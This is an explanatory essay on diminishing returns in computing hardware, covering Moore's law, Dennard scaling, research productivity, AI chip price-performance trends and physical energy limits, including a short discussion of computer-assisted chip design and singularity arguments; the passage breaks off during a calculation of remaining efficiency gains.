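# Diminishing returns in computing hardware and the effect of computer-assisted chip design

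## How progress can continue while returns diminish

For about half a century from the early 1970s, manufacturers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The industry calls this pattern Moore's law, after Gordon Moore, the engineer who first described such a trend. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) estimates that the research behind each doubling grew by a factor of 18 over the same period. This is an example of diminishing returns, in which each extra unit of input yields less output than the one before. The chip industry has kept up its pace by putting in more research, but research cannot grow forever. If that growth slows, computers that help engineers design the next computers might make up part of the shortfall, though how much is disputed.

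### Transistors and chip generations

A transistor is an electrical switch. In modern chips, current flows through a transistor along a channel of treated silicon, and an electrode above the channel, called the gate, turns the current on or off. An integrated circuit, or chip, holds many transistors on one piece of silicon. Manufacturers make chips by a process similar to printing. They project light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer, and chemical steps then add or remove material to form the circuit. The roboticist Brooks, in *The End of Moore’s Law*, points out that a circuit takes the same time to make regardless of how many components it contains, as long as the process works reliably. Packing more components into a circuit therefore makes each one cheaper.

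Shrinking works because a digital circuit only has to distinguish "yes" from "no". A smaller switch does this as well as a larger one, whereas a smaller battery stores less energy. Chips are also flat, so doubling the number of components in the same area only requires shrinking each length to about 71% of what it was. In Brooks's example of 25 doublings, the equipment has to become about 5,800 times more precise, while the number of components grows more than 33 million times.

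A chip generation, or node, is one step in manufacturing technology, which usually allows smaller or denser transistors than the step before. The industry names each generation by a length, such as "5 nm" (nanometres, or billionths of a metre). In earlier decades this length had a stable relation to the length of the transistor's gate, but that relation broke down after 2012, when manufacturers turned the channel upright into a fin. Soft Machines' *Moore's Law, past and future* dismisses the current names as a marketing device. A move from "3 nm" to "2 nm" does not mean that anything on the chip shrank by a third. The post recommends measuring the smallest area that a transistor can occupy, which is the distance between neighbouring gates multiplied by the distance between neighbouring wires.

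### What Moore claimed in 1965 and 1975

Moore's original claim, in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), was about cost. Adding components to a circuit spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, so the cost per component falls. But larger circuits fail more often in manufacture, and beyond a certain size this raises the cost per component again. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per circuit. Moore reported that this number had doubled roughly every year, and expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the 1965 cost per component, and 65,000 by 1975.

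The forecast held, although the evidence for it was thin. The trend line ran through five points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, and the earliest, for 1959, represented a single component rather than a circuit.

Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, explained the roughly 65,000-fold rise since 1959 in the number of components on the most complex chips. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, or 640 together. The remaining factor of about 100 came from "device and circuit cleverness", meaning designs that gave less of the surface to wiring and to the gaps between components. Moore saw no reason for the trends in chip size or line width to change in the next few years, but he expected only one more factor of four from cleverness because the densest designs already left little space unused. He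 therefore expected the doubling time to lengthen from one year to about two by the end of the decade. The growth from larger chips and finer lines alone supports this estimate, since a 640-fold increase over sixteen years is one doubling every 1.7 years.

The two-year doubling now called Moore's law began as the forecast of a slowdown, because one source of improvement was running out while the others would continue. The 1975 paper has no figures on how many engineers the work took, so it is evidence about the speed of progress but not about the research effort it required.

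### Density, speed and price-performance

Transistor density is the number of transistors per unit of chip area. A single processor's speed depends largely on its clock rate, the number of steps it takes per second. Price-performance is the computing performance one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. Writers have used the name "Moore's law" for all three.

For decades the distinction hardly mattered, because the three rose together. Moore observed in 1965 that smaller circuits could run faster on the same power per unit area, and engineers later called a rule of this kind Dennard scaling. The rule failed in the mid-2000s, when chips could no longer shed their heat, and clock speeds stalled while density kept rising.

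Constantin, in *The Transistor Cliff*, cites industry figures in which the cost per transistor stopped falling a few years later, in 2011, although transistors continued to shrink. On those figures, Moore's law in its original sense, which concerned components at the lowest cost, ended well before the law in its popular sense.

Even this does not show what happened to price-performance, because designers can get more computing out of each transistor. Chips for artificial intelligence (AI) are the clearest case. They specialise in multiplying large tables of numbers and store those numbers in shorter formats that take less work to process. *the pace of progress 4 years later*, a retrospective on chip forecasts, puts transistor density somewhat below its earlier trend. Over the same years, the performance of AI chips rose so fast that the author could not tell how much of the gain came from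 smaller transistors. Whether hardware progress is slowing therefore depends on which quantity is measured.

### Slower growth and lower returns

There is a second ambiguity, and it causes more confusion. "Progress is getting harder" may mean that the growth rate is falling, so that a doubling which used to take two years now takes three. It may also mean that each unit of research effort buys less growth. Either can be true without the other. Bloom and colleagues connect them in one line:

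*growth rate = research productivity × research effort*

Research effort can be measured by dividing spending on research and development (R&D) by the wage of skilled workers. The result is the number of researchers the money could hire, and it includes spending on equipment and materials as well as salaries. Research productivity is the growth rate divided by that number. By definition, then, the growth rate equals research productivity times research effort. This equation is useful because it shows that any account of progress has to cover both factors.

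Suppose 100 researchers keep transistor counts doubling every two years. This is a continuously compounded growth rate of about 35% a year, or 0.35 percentage points per researcher. Some years later, the same two-year doubling takes 200 researchers. Transistor counts are still growing exponentially at the same rate, so a chart on a logarithmic scale still shows the same straight line, but research productivity has halved to 0.175 points per researcher. The table compares this case with some others.

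| Case | Researchers | Growth per researcher (points a year) | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 0.35 | 35% | 2 years |
| Productivity halves, staff doubles | 200 | 0.175 | 35% | 2 years |
| Productivity halves, staff stays the same | 100 | 0.175 | 17.5% | 4 years |
| Productivity stays the same, staff doubles | 200 | 0.35 | 70% | 1 year |
| Productivity stays the same, staff halves | 50 | 0.35 | 17.5% | 4 years |

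A chart of chip density is not enough to determine which row applies. Growth of 17.5% a year could result from harder problems or a smaller research budget, and growth of 35% could result from stable returns or from sharply lower returns offset by a large increase in hiring. Bloom and colleagues assume that density has grown by a steady 35% a year since 1971, and they attribute the whole fall in productivity to rising research effort. If growth has in fact slowed, productivity has fallen further than they estimate, so reports that Moore's law has slowed do not undermine their finding.

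The identity also shows why human effort alone cannot sustain the pattern indefinitely. If productivity halves every ten years, the research staff must double every ten years to hold the growth rate steady, so 100 researchers become 3,200 after 50 years. Eventually the industry runs short of money or engineers, and the growth rate starts to fall. Returns can diminish for a long time before the industry's products start to improve more slowly.

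How much returns seem to diminish depends on how progress is measured. Bloom and colleagues count ideas as proportional improvements, so going from one million transistors to two million counts as much as going from one billion to two billion. Counted in transistors, the second step is a thousand times larger. If 100 researchers achieved the first step and 200 the second, each member of the later group added 500 times as many transistors. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been a more accurate title for their paper. Their measure is sensible if users gain about as much from each doubling as from the last, but someone who values computing by the raw number of operations would see no decline.

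### The dispute over self-assisted design

Self-assisted design is the feedback loop in which engineers use better computers to design still better ones. Computer-aided design software simulates, generates, lays out and checks circuits, and a faster computer lets engineers run more of it on larger circuits. When Moore proposed Moore's law in 1965, he also suggested that "design automation procedures" might one day turn a logic diagram into a working circuit "without any special engineering". In the identity, such help appears as higher research productivity, because the same spending buys more growth. Chip designers already used computers during the decades that Bloom and colleagues studied, so the fall in productivity they measured already includes the gains from computer-aided design.

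The loop has attracted most attention in arguments about a technological singularity, a hypothetical event in which technological growth accelerates beyond human control. I. J. Good and Ray Kurzweil are its best-known theorists. Critics argue that the evidence suggests progress is slowing, citing the stall in clock speeds, Jonathan Huebner's finding of a long decline in patents per technical worker, and the archaeologist Joseph Tainter's work on the collapse of ancient states.

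Tainter (2006) argues in *Social complexity and sustainability* that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, which means adding specialised parts, roles and institutions and takes labour and energy. The marginal return falls, he argues, because societies first use the solutions that take the least labour and energy. A long period of falling returns leaves a society vulnerable to collapse, which Tainter (1988) defines in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* as the rapid loss of an established level of complexity.

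These objections do not all address the same claim. The stall in clock speeds means that one measure grew more slowly, while others kept improving. The patent figures concern returns to effort, but they cover inventors in general, and patents do not all represent the same amount of progress. Tainter's thesis is also about returns, so a steady trend in transistor counts would not refute it. He uses marginal return, the gain from one more unit of effort, which differs slightly from research productivity, the average gain per unit of effort. The two are equal if researchers never duplicate each other's work, but if they do, the last researcher to join adds less than the average.

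Another objection concerns software rather than hardware. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, argued that human-level AI would not arrive by 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, he thought the necessary software would require either a far deeper understanding of the brain or some way to do without it. Whether chips keep doubling on schedule would not settle whether he is right about software.

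Proponents reply that hardware improvements speed up later hardware improvements. They consider past trends a poor guide because people did most of the designing, whereas machines will do more of it in future. Research effort can indeed grow without more engineers if computers take over their work, but the next step also gets harder. Progress speeds up if each better computer adds more to the research than the next step requires; otherwise, the feedback only softens the decline. The computer designer Jeff Hawkins has raised the further possibility that computers will run into a limit on size and speed in any case, so that self-improving machines would reach the same end point a little sooner. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much computers add to research compared with how much harder it becomes, and examples of computers helping with design do not resolve it.

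Trends in density, speed, energy use and price can show whether growth has slowed, and on which measure, but not how much research the growth required. Studies of R&D spending and staff measure that research effort, so they test the claim that returns are diminishing directly. Physics can set limits on some kinds of improvement, but even when a limit is far off, the steps towards it may be too expensive.

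The history of design software can show whether earlier computers raised engineers' output enough to keep up with the growing size of chips. Tests of AI in chip design can show whether current systems do better, although saving time on one task may not shorten a project much if another task is holding it up. Researchers can use mathematical models to calculate how strong the feedback loop between computers and chip design would have to be for progress to accelerate, but the models cannot supply the missing numbers. Comparing the chip industry with Tainter's historical cases could show whether it shares their pattern of rising complexity and falling returns, and whether that pattern makes an industry fragile in the way that it made some societies fragile.

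## Measured trends in chip density, speed, energy use and price

Clock speeds have hardly changed since about 2005, and transistor counts have fallen slightly behind Moore's law. AI chips have improved faster than Moore's law on some measures and much more slowly on others. Each figure depends on which chips are in the dataset, and most figures describe a chip's specifications rather than its performance on real work.

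### Clock speed and the end of Dennard scaling

Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had a clock rate of up to 740 kHz, or 740,000 steps per second, according to *CPU DB*, a database of microprocessor history. In 2002 a version of Intel's Pentium 4 became the first processor to pass 3 GHz, or three billion steps per second. Clock rates had doubled about 12 times in 31 years. Top speeds then stayed between 3 and 4 GHz for 11 years, according to ADMIN Magazine, apart from special cases such as a liquid-cooled mainframe. At the earlier pace, they would have reached nearly 60 GHz by the end of that period. Even the record for overclocking, or running a processor above its rated speed, was 9.1 GHz in March 2024, according to *All-optical computing with beyond 100-GHz clock rates* (2025).

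Clock speeds stalled because of heat. A transistor that switches at every clock step uses roughly this much power:

*P = CV²f*

Here V is the supply voltage, f is the clock frequency, and C is the capacitance, the electric charge the transistor stores per volt. Charging and discharging the transistor takes about CV² of energy, and this happens f times per second.

Dennard scaling, which dates from 1974, describes what happens to this power when transistors shrink. Suppose engineers divide every dimension of a transistor by a factor k. The area that holds charge falls by k² while the insulating layer becomes thinner by k, so the capacitance falls by k. The engineers also divide the voltage by k, which keeps the electric field inside the transistor the same. The smaller transistor can switch faster, so they multiply the frequency by k. The new power per transistor is:

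*(C/k) × (V/k)² × (kf) = CV²f/k² = P/k²*

The same area now holds k² times as many transistors, and each uses 1/k² times as much power, so power per unit of area is unchanged. If k is about 1.41, a new generation has twice as many transistors running 41% faster, with no extra heat to remove.

If the voltage stays fixed, the result is very different:

*(C/k) × V² × (kf) = CV²f = P*

Each transistor uses as much power as before, but the same area holds k² times as many, so power per unit of area (power density) rises by a factor of k². With the same value of k, power density doubles every generation and is 32 times higher after five. If the frequency is also kept fixed, power per transistor falls by a factor of k, but power density still grows by 41% per generation because the number of transistors rises by a factor of k².

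Voltage stopped falling at its earlier pace. A transistor turns on only above a threshold voltage, and if engineers lower that threshold, more current leaks through transistors that should be off. According to *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025), these effects set a minimum power for each transistor, and Dennard scaling broke down around 2006. Designers had met the problem by 2004, when Intel cancelled two planned processors, Tejas and Jayhawk.

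Energy per switch shows the same break. Under Dennard scaling this energy, CV², falls by a factor of k³ in each generation, but with a fixed voltage it falls only by a factor of k. Progress on a logarithmic scale should then slow to a third of its former rate. Trend lines on the blog Shape of Code show switching energy falling by about 41% a year in the earlier period and about 20% a year in the later one, which is a little over 40% of the former rate on a logarithmic scale. The slowdown was slightly smaller than predicted because engineers could still lower the voltage a little, although they found it hard to go below 1 volt.

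### More cores instead of faster ones

Manufacturers responded by putting several processing units, called cores, on one chip. Projections from that time suggested that ordinary cooling would soon be unable to remove the heat from a single, increasingly powerful core, according to *General-Purpose Multicore Architectures* (2024). Several simpler cores produce less heat per unit of area and can work on different tasks at once. AMD's latest server processors, which began shipping in November 2026, have up to 256 cores (TechSpot, *AMD launches Zen 6 Epyc 9006 series with up to 256 cores*, 2026).

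Extra cores help only with work that a program can divide. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, it runs less than ten times faster on 256 cores than on one. Such programs still depend on single-core performance, and its growth has slowed sharply. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* cites a 2018 lecture in which the computer architects John Hennessy and David Patterson put this growth at 52% a year in the 1980s and 3% by 2018. *KHARMA* (2024) uses public benchmark scores and estimates a higher rate of about 9% a year since 2008. Even at that rate, single-core performance takes about eight years to double, compared with less than two years in the 1980s. Most of the remaining gains come from completing more instructions in each clock cycle.

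The same work gives a growth rate of about 40% a year for graphics processing units (GPUs) between 2006 and 2023. GPUs have many small cores that carry out the same operation on different data, which suits both drawing images, their original purpose, and the calculations in AI. They leave out much of the circuitry that helps a general-purpose processor run a single sequence of instructions quickly, which makes room for more arithmetic circuits. GPUs could therefore keep using extra transistors to improve performance after clock speeds stalled.

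### Transistor counts and density

The most recent broad evidence on transistor counts comes from a database of GPUs and central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey and Zachary Schmidt began it in about 2021, building on earlier collections, including one from Stanford. They later worked with Neil Thompson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and MIT released the database at a supercomputing conference on 17 November 2026 (Koomey 2026, *MIT processor database just released*).

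*What's next for computing?* (Koomey, 2026) compares the geometric mean of CPU transistor counts in each year from 1975 to 2025 with a line that doubles every two years. Using the geometric mean keeps a few very large chips from dominating the average. CPUs have fallen behind the two-year line, and Koomey concludes that Moore's law is "definitely slowing". The graph also includes a single trend line fitted to the whole period, which can show that the average pace was slower than doubling every two years, but not when the slowdown began.

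A rougher estimate of the shortfall comes from The Stochastic Parrot's *Moore's law, checked against 247 real chips* (2026), an automated analysis on an anonymous website. It uses Wikipedia's list of microprocessors from 1970 to 2026 and gives a doubling time for transistor counts of 2.12 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.05 to 2.20. Over fifty years, doubling every 2.12 years instead of every two leaves chips with less than 40% of the transistors that Moore's law implies.

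When the list is split at its median year, the doubling time is 2.08 years in the earlier half and 2.44 years in the later half. Chance could explain this difference (p = 0.16). The list is also a poor sample for detecting a change because its later entries vary so much. A steady trend explains 88% of the variation in the earlier half and only 35% in the later half. Koomey's database is better evidence that a slowdown has happened, while the Wikipedia figures suggest it has been mild so far.

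For *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (2019), Sun, Agostini and colleagues collected data on more than 4,000 CPUs and GPUs. They concluded that smaller transistors were still critical to keeping Moore's law valid, but that design improvements were becoming more important.

Transistor counts can also rise without any gain in density, because manufacturers can make larger chips. Cerebras's WSE-3 is a single processor that takes up a whole silicon wafer. It has 4 trillion transistors, according to PCIM's *Final transistor count update of 2025* (2025), compared with 153 billion in the AMD chip that held the GPU record until late 2024. Nvidia's chips had grown close to the largest area that manufacturing equipment can print at once, so the company began joining two pieces of silicon into one processor in its 2024 generation, Blackwell. A table of transistor counts may list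 such a processor as one chip.

Density now improves unevenly. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of most advanced chips, advertised a gain of about 15% in overall density for its "2 nm" generation over the "3 nm" one, whereas a full generation once doubled density. The circuits that store data on a processor have shrunk more slowly than those that do arithmetic. By TSMC's figures, a cell holding one bit of on-chip memory measured 0.021 square micrometres in both the "5 nm" process and the main version of the "3 nm" process. If such memory covers half of a chip and does not shrink, halving the area of everything else makes the chip only a quarter smaller.

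### Cost per transistor

The cost of a transistor is the cost of a finished wafer divided by the number of working transistors on it. A denser generation therefore makes transistors cheaper only if the number per wafer rises faster than the wafer's cost. When density doubled, transistors could get cheaper despite a large increase in wafer cost. If density rises by only 15%, each transistor becomes more expensive once wafer cost rises by more than 15%.

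Sources agree that the cost trend changed in about 2011 or 2012 but differ on how much. The industry figures that Constantin cites show the cost rising after its 2011 low and returning to roughly its 2005 level at the "3 nm" generation. TechInsights' *History of the Microprocessor, Part 3* describes a milder change, in which cost improvements began to fall short of Moore's prediction by 2012. Both accounts depend on outside estimates because manufacturers do not publish their costs. On either account, a chip designer who doubles the number of transistors can no longer expect to pay about the same for the chip.

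### Energy per operation

The energy efficiency of computing has doubled about every 1.57 years since the 1940s, a trend known as Koomey's law, after Jonathan Koomey. One operation took about 100 joules in the 1940s and takes around a trillionth of a joule (a picojoule) in modern AI chips, according to *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These figures are consistent with the doubling time, since an improvement of 14 orders of magnitude is about 46 doublings, which would take 73 years at that pace. However, the operations are not identical, because a modern chip may be multiplying much shorter numbers than earlier computers did.

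According to the same source, the trend is flattening as chips approach an estimated minimum of about a tenth of a picojoule per operation for present transistor technology. Starting from one picojoule, that leaves little more than three doublings of energy efficiency. An MIT Technology Review article from October 2026 also says Koomey's law is beginning to slow, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026).

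The energy needed for one AI calculation can fall fast even while the energy needed to switch a transistor falls slowly. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) selected the fastest Nvidia GPU of each year from 2007 to 2025 for which they could find a price. The number of 16-bit operations per second that these chips perform per watt doubled every 1.57 years, the same pace as Koomey's law. (A 16-bit number is stored as sixteen digits, each a one or a zero.) Much of the gain came from circuits specialised for AI arithmetic and from a switch to shorter numbers.

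The rated power of each year's leading chip rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025. Under Dennard scaling, a chip of fixed size would have gained performance without using more power.

### The speed of AI chips

Del Sozzo and colleagues, who include Neil Thompson of the MIT database, also measured trends across all 102 data-centre GPUs they identified. They took most specifications from Nvidia's documents and fitted a steady exponential trend to each specification.

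| Measure, 2007–2025 | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 62.3% | 1.4 years |
| 32-bit operations per second | 51.4% | 1.7 years |
| 64-bit operations per second, chips with many 64-bit units | 40.1% | 2.1 years |
| 64-bit operations per second, chips with few 64-bit units | 20.1% | 3.8 years |
| Memory capacity | 23.4% | 3.3 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 22.6% | 3.4 years |
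| Price at launch | 14.8% | 5.0 years |
| Rated power | 4.6% | 15 years |

The 16-bit and 32-bit rates are faster than a doubling every two years, but some of the improvement came from one-time changes to Nvidia's hardware. Before 2016, its GPUs had no hardware for 16-bit numbers and processed them at 32-bit speed. Nvidia added that hardware in 2016 and introduced Tensor Cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, in 2017. Together these changes raised 16-bit performance about tenfold.

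Designers have also taken chip space from 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations often need, and given it to the arithmetic used in AI. Nvidia's 64-bit performance peaked in 2022 and then declined, so its recent chips are better for AI development but can be worse for work such as weather forecasting.

Some published rates are much higher because of the choice of number format. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, refers to a 1,000-fold gain in AI performance between 2016 and 2024, or 138% a year. This gain is the difference between 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second on the earlier chip and 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second on the later one. Performance usually doubles when the length of the numbers halves, so the shorter format accounts for a factor of about four. The later figure also applies only when the chip can skip zeros in the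 data, which doubles it. Without these changes, the gain is closer to 130-fold, or 84% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues object to projecting Huang's law forward because number formats cannot keep getting shorter.

### The price of AI computing

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, calculates the performance per dollar of the AI chips sold in each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. It divides the chips' total peak performance by what their owners paid, in constant 2025 dollars, so chips that sold widely count for more. The series covers 24 chips from companies including Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei.

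To compare chips that use different number formats, Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second gets the same score as one that performs 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations. This removes most of the advantage that shorter numbers give in Huang's law.

On this measure, performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. Growth was only about 6% a year between 2023 and mid-2024, then rose to roughly a doubling per year as buyers moved from Nvidia's H100 and H200 to its newer Blackwell chips. The H100 and H200 accounted for about 70% of spending in the second quarter of 2024, and by the last quarter of 2025 two Blackwell products, the GB200 and GB300, accounted for nearly 80%.

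By then most of the switch had happened, and the average improved by only 2% or 3% over the previous quarter. The series therefore covers essentially one change of generation. Epoch AI calculated the confidence interval by resampling the twelve quarters, so the interval does not account for the chance that the next generation will bring a much larger or smaller step. The growth estimate also depends on the start and end points, and the first and last quarters alone imply growth of about 40% a year.

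A longer comparison gives some support to the 49% figure. Epoch AI estimates that the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did at its launch in 2016, after inflation, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Using unrounded numbers, it puts the gain in price-performance at 37-fold over the nine years to 2025, which is also 49% a year. Price-performance in 2023–2025 therefore grew at about its average rate since 2016, although comparing two chips gives little information about the years between them.

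In the nine-year comparison, computing per dollar rose because performance grew by about 80% a year while the price grew by about 21% a year. Buyers in the classic period of Moore's law expected a faster chip for about the same price, but now they get more computing per dollar only by buying a much more expensive chip.

Other estimates of growth in price-performance are lower. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit operations per dollar grew 41% a year across Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, without adjusting for inflation. They contrast this with 30% in earlier work by Epoch AI, which covered about 170 devices, including some that few people used, and treated Tensor Cores separately from ordinary cores. Performance per dollar doubles in about 2.6 years at 30% annual growth and in 1.7 years at 49%. Over a decade, it grows 14-fold at the lower rate and 54-fold at the higher one, so forecasts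 depend a good deal on the choice of sample.

### What the price-performance figures leave out

All these series use peak specifications. Nvidia calculates peak performance at a "boost" clock speed that a GPU can hold for only a limited time before it overheats. Real programs also wait for data and other chips. According to Constantin, GPUs training an AI model spend 30% to 75% of their time calculating, at best. If software raises this share, users get more from the same chip, but none of the price-performance series includes the improvement.

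Number formats remain a problem even after Epoch AI's correction. According to Nvidia's specifications, the B300, a GPU of the same generation as the GB300, performs 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second or 4,500 trillion 8-bit ones. Multiplying by the number of bits gives scores of 56,000 and 36,000, so the same chip scores more than 50% higher with the 4-bit format. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* avoids this by using 32-bit performance throughout, but modern AI training mostly uses numbers with fewer bits, so the series can understate what developers gain. It also leaves out electricity and cooling.

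Chip prices include the seller's profit. Epoch AI uses market prices for Nvidia's chips, but for chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres, it uses what those companies pay their manufacturing partners. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e provides about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. Better engineering may explain some of this advantage, but the rest exists only because Nvidia charges a high margin. If Nvidia cut its prices, measured progress would speed up without any change in technology. Epoch AI's estimate of the H100's price fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Many prices are also uncertain because large buyers negotiate privately. Del Sozzo and colleagues could not find usable prices for about a third of their GPUs.

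Memory is the most serious omission. A chip has to fetch two numbers before it can multiply them, and memory bandwidth is the rate at which it can fetch data. Constantin cites a 90,000-fold rise in peak arithmetic performance over 20 years, against a 30-fold rise in memory bandwidth. Bandwidth has kept pace somewhat better in Nvidia's GPUs since 2016, when the company began to use high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips with a very wide connection to the processor. But the number of 16-bit operations per unit of bandwidth still grew by 32.5% a year in the data of Del Sozzo and colleagues. A program therefore has to do more and more arithmetic with each piece of data it fetches to keep the chip busy.

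Progress per dollar has been slow for work limited by memory. Without adjusting for inflation, memory bandwidth per dollar in Nvidia data-centre GPUs grew by only 7.8% a year between 2007 and 2025, and memory capacity per dollar by 9.0%. At those rates, bandwidth per dollar doubles in about nine years and capacity per dollar in about eight. In 2023 Constantin put the price of the most advanced high-bandwidth memory at $120 per gigabyte, against about $3 for ordinary memory.

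Epoch AI's prices cover the AI processor and the memory on its module, but not the rest of the server. The series ends in 2025, so it excludes any later change in memory prices.

### Which measures have slowed

| Measure | Earlier pace | Recent pace |
|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | Doubling every 2.6 years, 1971–2002 | Little change |
| Single-core performance | 52% a year in the 1980s | 3% to 9% a year |
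| Transistors per CPU | Doubling about every two years | Somewhat slower |
| Cost per transistor | Falling until about 2011 | Slower decline, or an increase |
| Energy per transistor switch | Falling 41% a year | Falling 20% a year |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 49% a year, 2016–2025 | 49% a year, 2023–2025 |

The measures that have slowed most describe individual transistors or work that a program cannot split into parallel parts. Performance per dollar has kept its pace on AI chips, where designers can use extra transistors for many copies of the same arithmetic unit. Part of that improvement came from Tensor Cores and numbers with fewer bits. Further gains of this kind would need a different source, so the steady 49% growth in performance per dollar is weaker evidence about the next decade than it appears.

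Buyers have also hidden some of the slowdown by spending more. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computing power sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Its quarterly sales figures show that spending on AI chips rose about 2.5-fold between the last quarters of 2023 and 2024, while performance per dollar rose 1.4-fold. Over the following year, spending rose 1.6-fold and performance per dollar 1.8-fold. Higher spending therefore accounted for most of the growth in the first year and a little under half in the second. The MIT Technology Review article estimates that six of the largest cloud companies will spend more than $700 billion on computing infrastructure in 2026, about twice the record they set in 2025.

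## Physical limits and the room that remains

Published estimates suggest that current chip technology could become about 200 times more energy-efficient, while physics would allow a gain of a million times or more for any computer that discards information as it works. These limits concern energy because a chip turns nearly all its electricity into heat, which has to be removed.

### The Landauer limit

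In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

*E = kT ln 2*

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At 300 kelvin, or 27 °C, the result is:

*(1.38 × 10⁻²³) × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules*

One joule is therefore enough for about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures.

Erasing a bit means setting it to zero whatever its earlier value. The memory could have been in either of two states before, but only one is possible afterwards. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow the total number of possible states to fall, so the surroundings must take in heat to compensate. Ordinary logic circuits discard information constantly. An AND gate, for example, has two inputs and one output, and three of the four possible input combinations give 0, so an output of 0 does not reveal what the inputs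 were. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) reports that an experiment in 2012 confirmed this link between erasure and heat, known as Landauer's principle.

Nvidia's H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second at 700 watts, so each operation takes about 0.7 picojoules, or roughly 240 million times the Landauer limit for one bit. Much of this gap exists because an operation involves many bits and logic gates. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts the energy per switch of a single gate at between a thousand and a million times the limit. Measurements collected in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) imply a higher range, from about 35,000 to 35 million times the limit.

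### Why today's transistors will stop earlier

Almost all processors use CMOS (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor) transistors. A CMOS circuit stores each bit as electric charge and loses most of the stored energy as heat when it discharges. *The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)* (2026), a chip-design paper, therefore treats the energy needed to charge the gates as a more realistic minimum than the Landauer limit.

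Ho and colleagues estimate that the minimum for this energy lies between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules. If the energy barrier protecting a bit were only kT ln 2, random thermal motion would flip the bit about half the time. Each extra 2.3 kT makes such a flip ten times rarer, so a reliable switch needs one or two orders of magnitude more energy than the Landauer limit.

The limit also depends on how many transistors have to switch in each operation. A minimal circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers has about 300 transistors, and perhaps a tenth of them switch during one operation, which gives a minimum of 30 switches. Real chips also need control circuits. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle. Even if only a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that third is about ten times as many as the multiplier itself should need. Ho and colleagues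 therefore allow for up to 3,000 switches per 4-bit operation.

Wires probably use more energy than transistors in modern chips. Charging either takes about CV² of energy, where C is capacitance and V is voltage, and a wire's capacitance grows with its length. Making a wire thinner barely changes its capacitance per unit of length, which stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre between 2007 and 2022. Shrinking a chip therefore saves energy in the wires mainly by making them shorter.

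Lowering the voltage would help more. Reducing it from today's 0.7 volts to 0.2 volts would cut the energy per switch about 12-fold. In theory a transistor can work at 0.036 volts, but at that voltage it carries only about four times as much current when on as when off, which is too little for complex circuits. Circuits also run more slowly at low voltage, so current has more time to leak during each operation. Studies of several circuits found that total energy use is lowest near 0.2 volts.

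At the midpoints of these ranges, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per 4-bit operation. Ho and colleagues sampled many random combinations of values from the ranges, which gave a central estimate for the limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. To compare this with the H100, they assume that multiplying numbers with four times as many bits takes 16 times as much energy. The limit is then 207 times the H100's efficiency, with a one-standard-deviation range of roughly 40 to 1,000 times.

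The size of the gap depends on that conversion. On actual chips, halving the length of the numbers usually doubles performance, so a 4-bit operation would take about a quarter as much energy as a 16-bit one. On this basis, the gap between the H100 and the limit is about 800-fold, and designers could close part of it by building more efficient 4-bit circuits.

### Forethought's six orders of magnitude

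Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, estimates that chip technology could improve by about six orders of magnitude in total, including the two that remain for CMOS and further gains from technologies beyond it.

The estimate begins with the Landauer limit, rounded to 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and gives out one, so it discards at least 8 bits. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Current chips perform about 10¹³, so the room for improvement is:

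*(3 × 10¹⁹) / 10¹³ = 3 × 10⁶*

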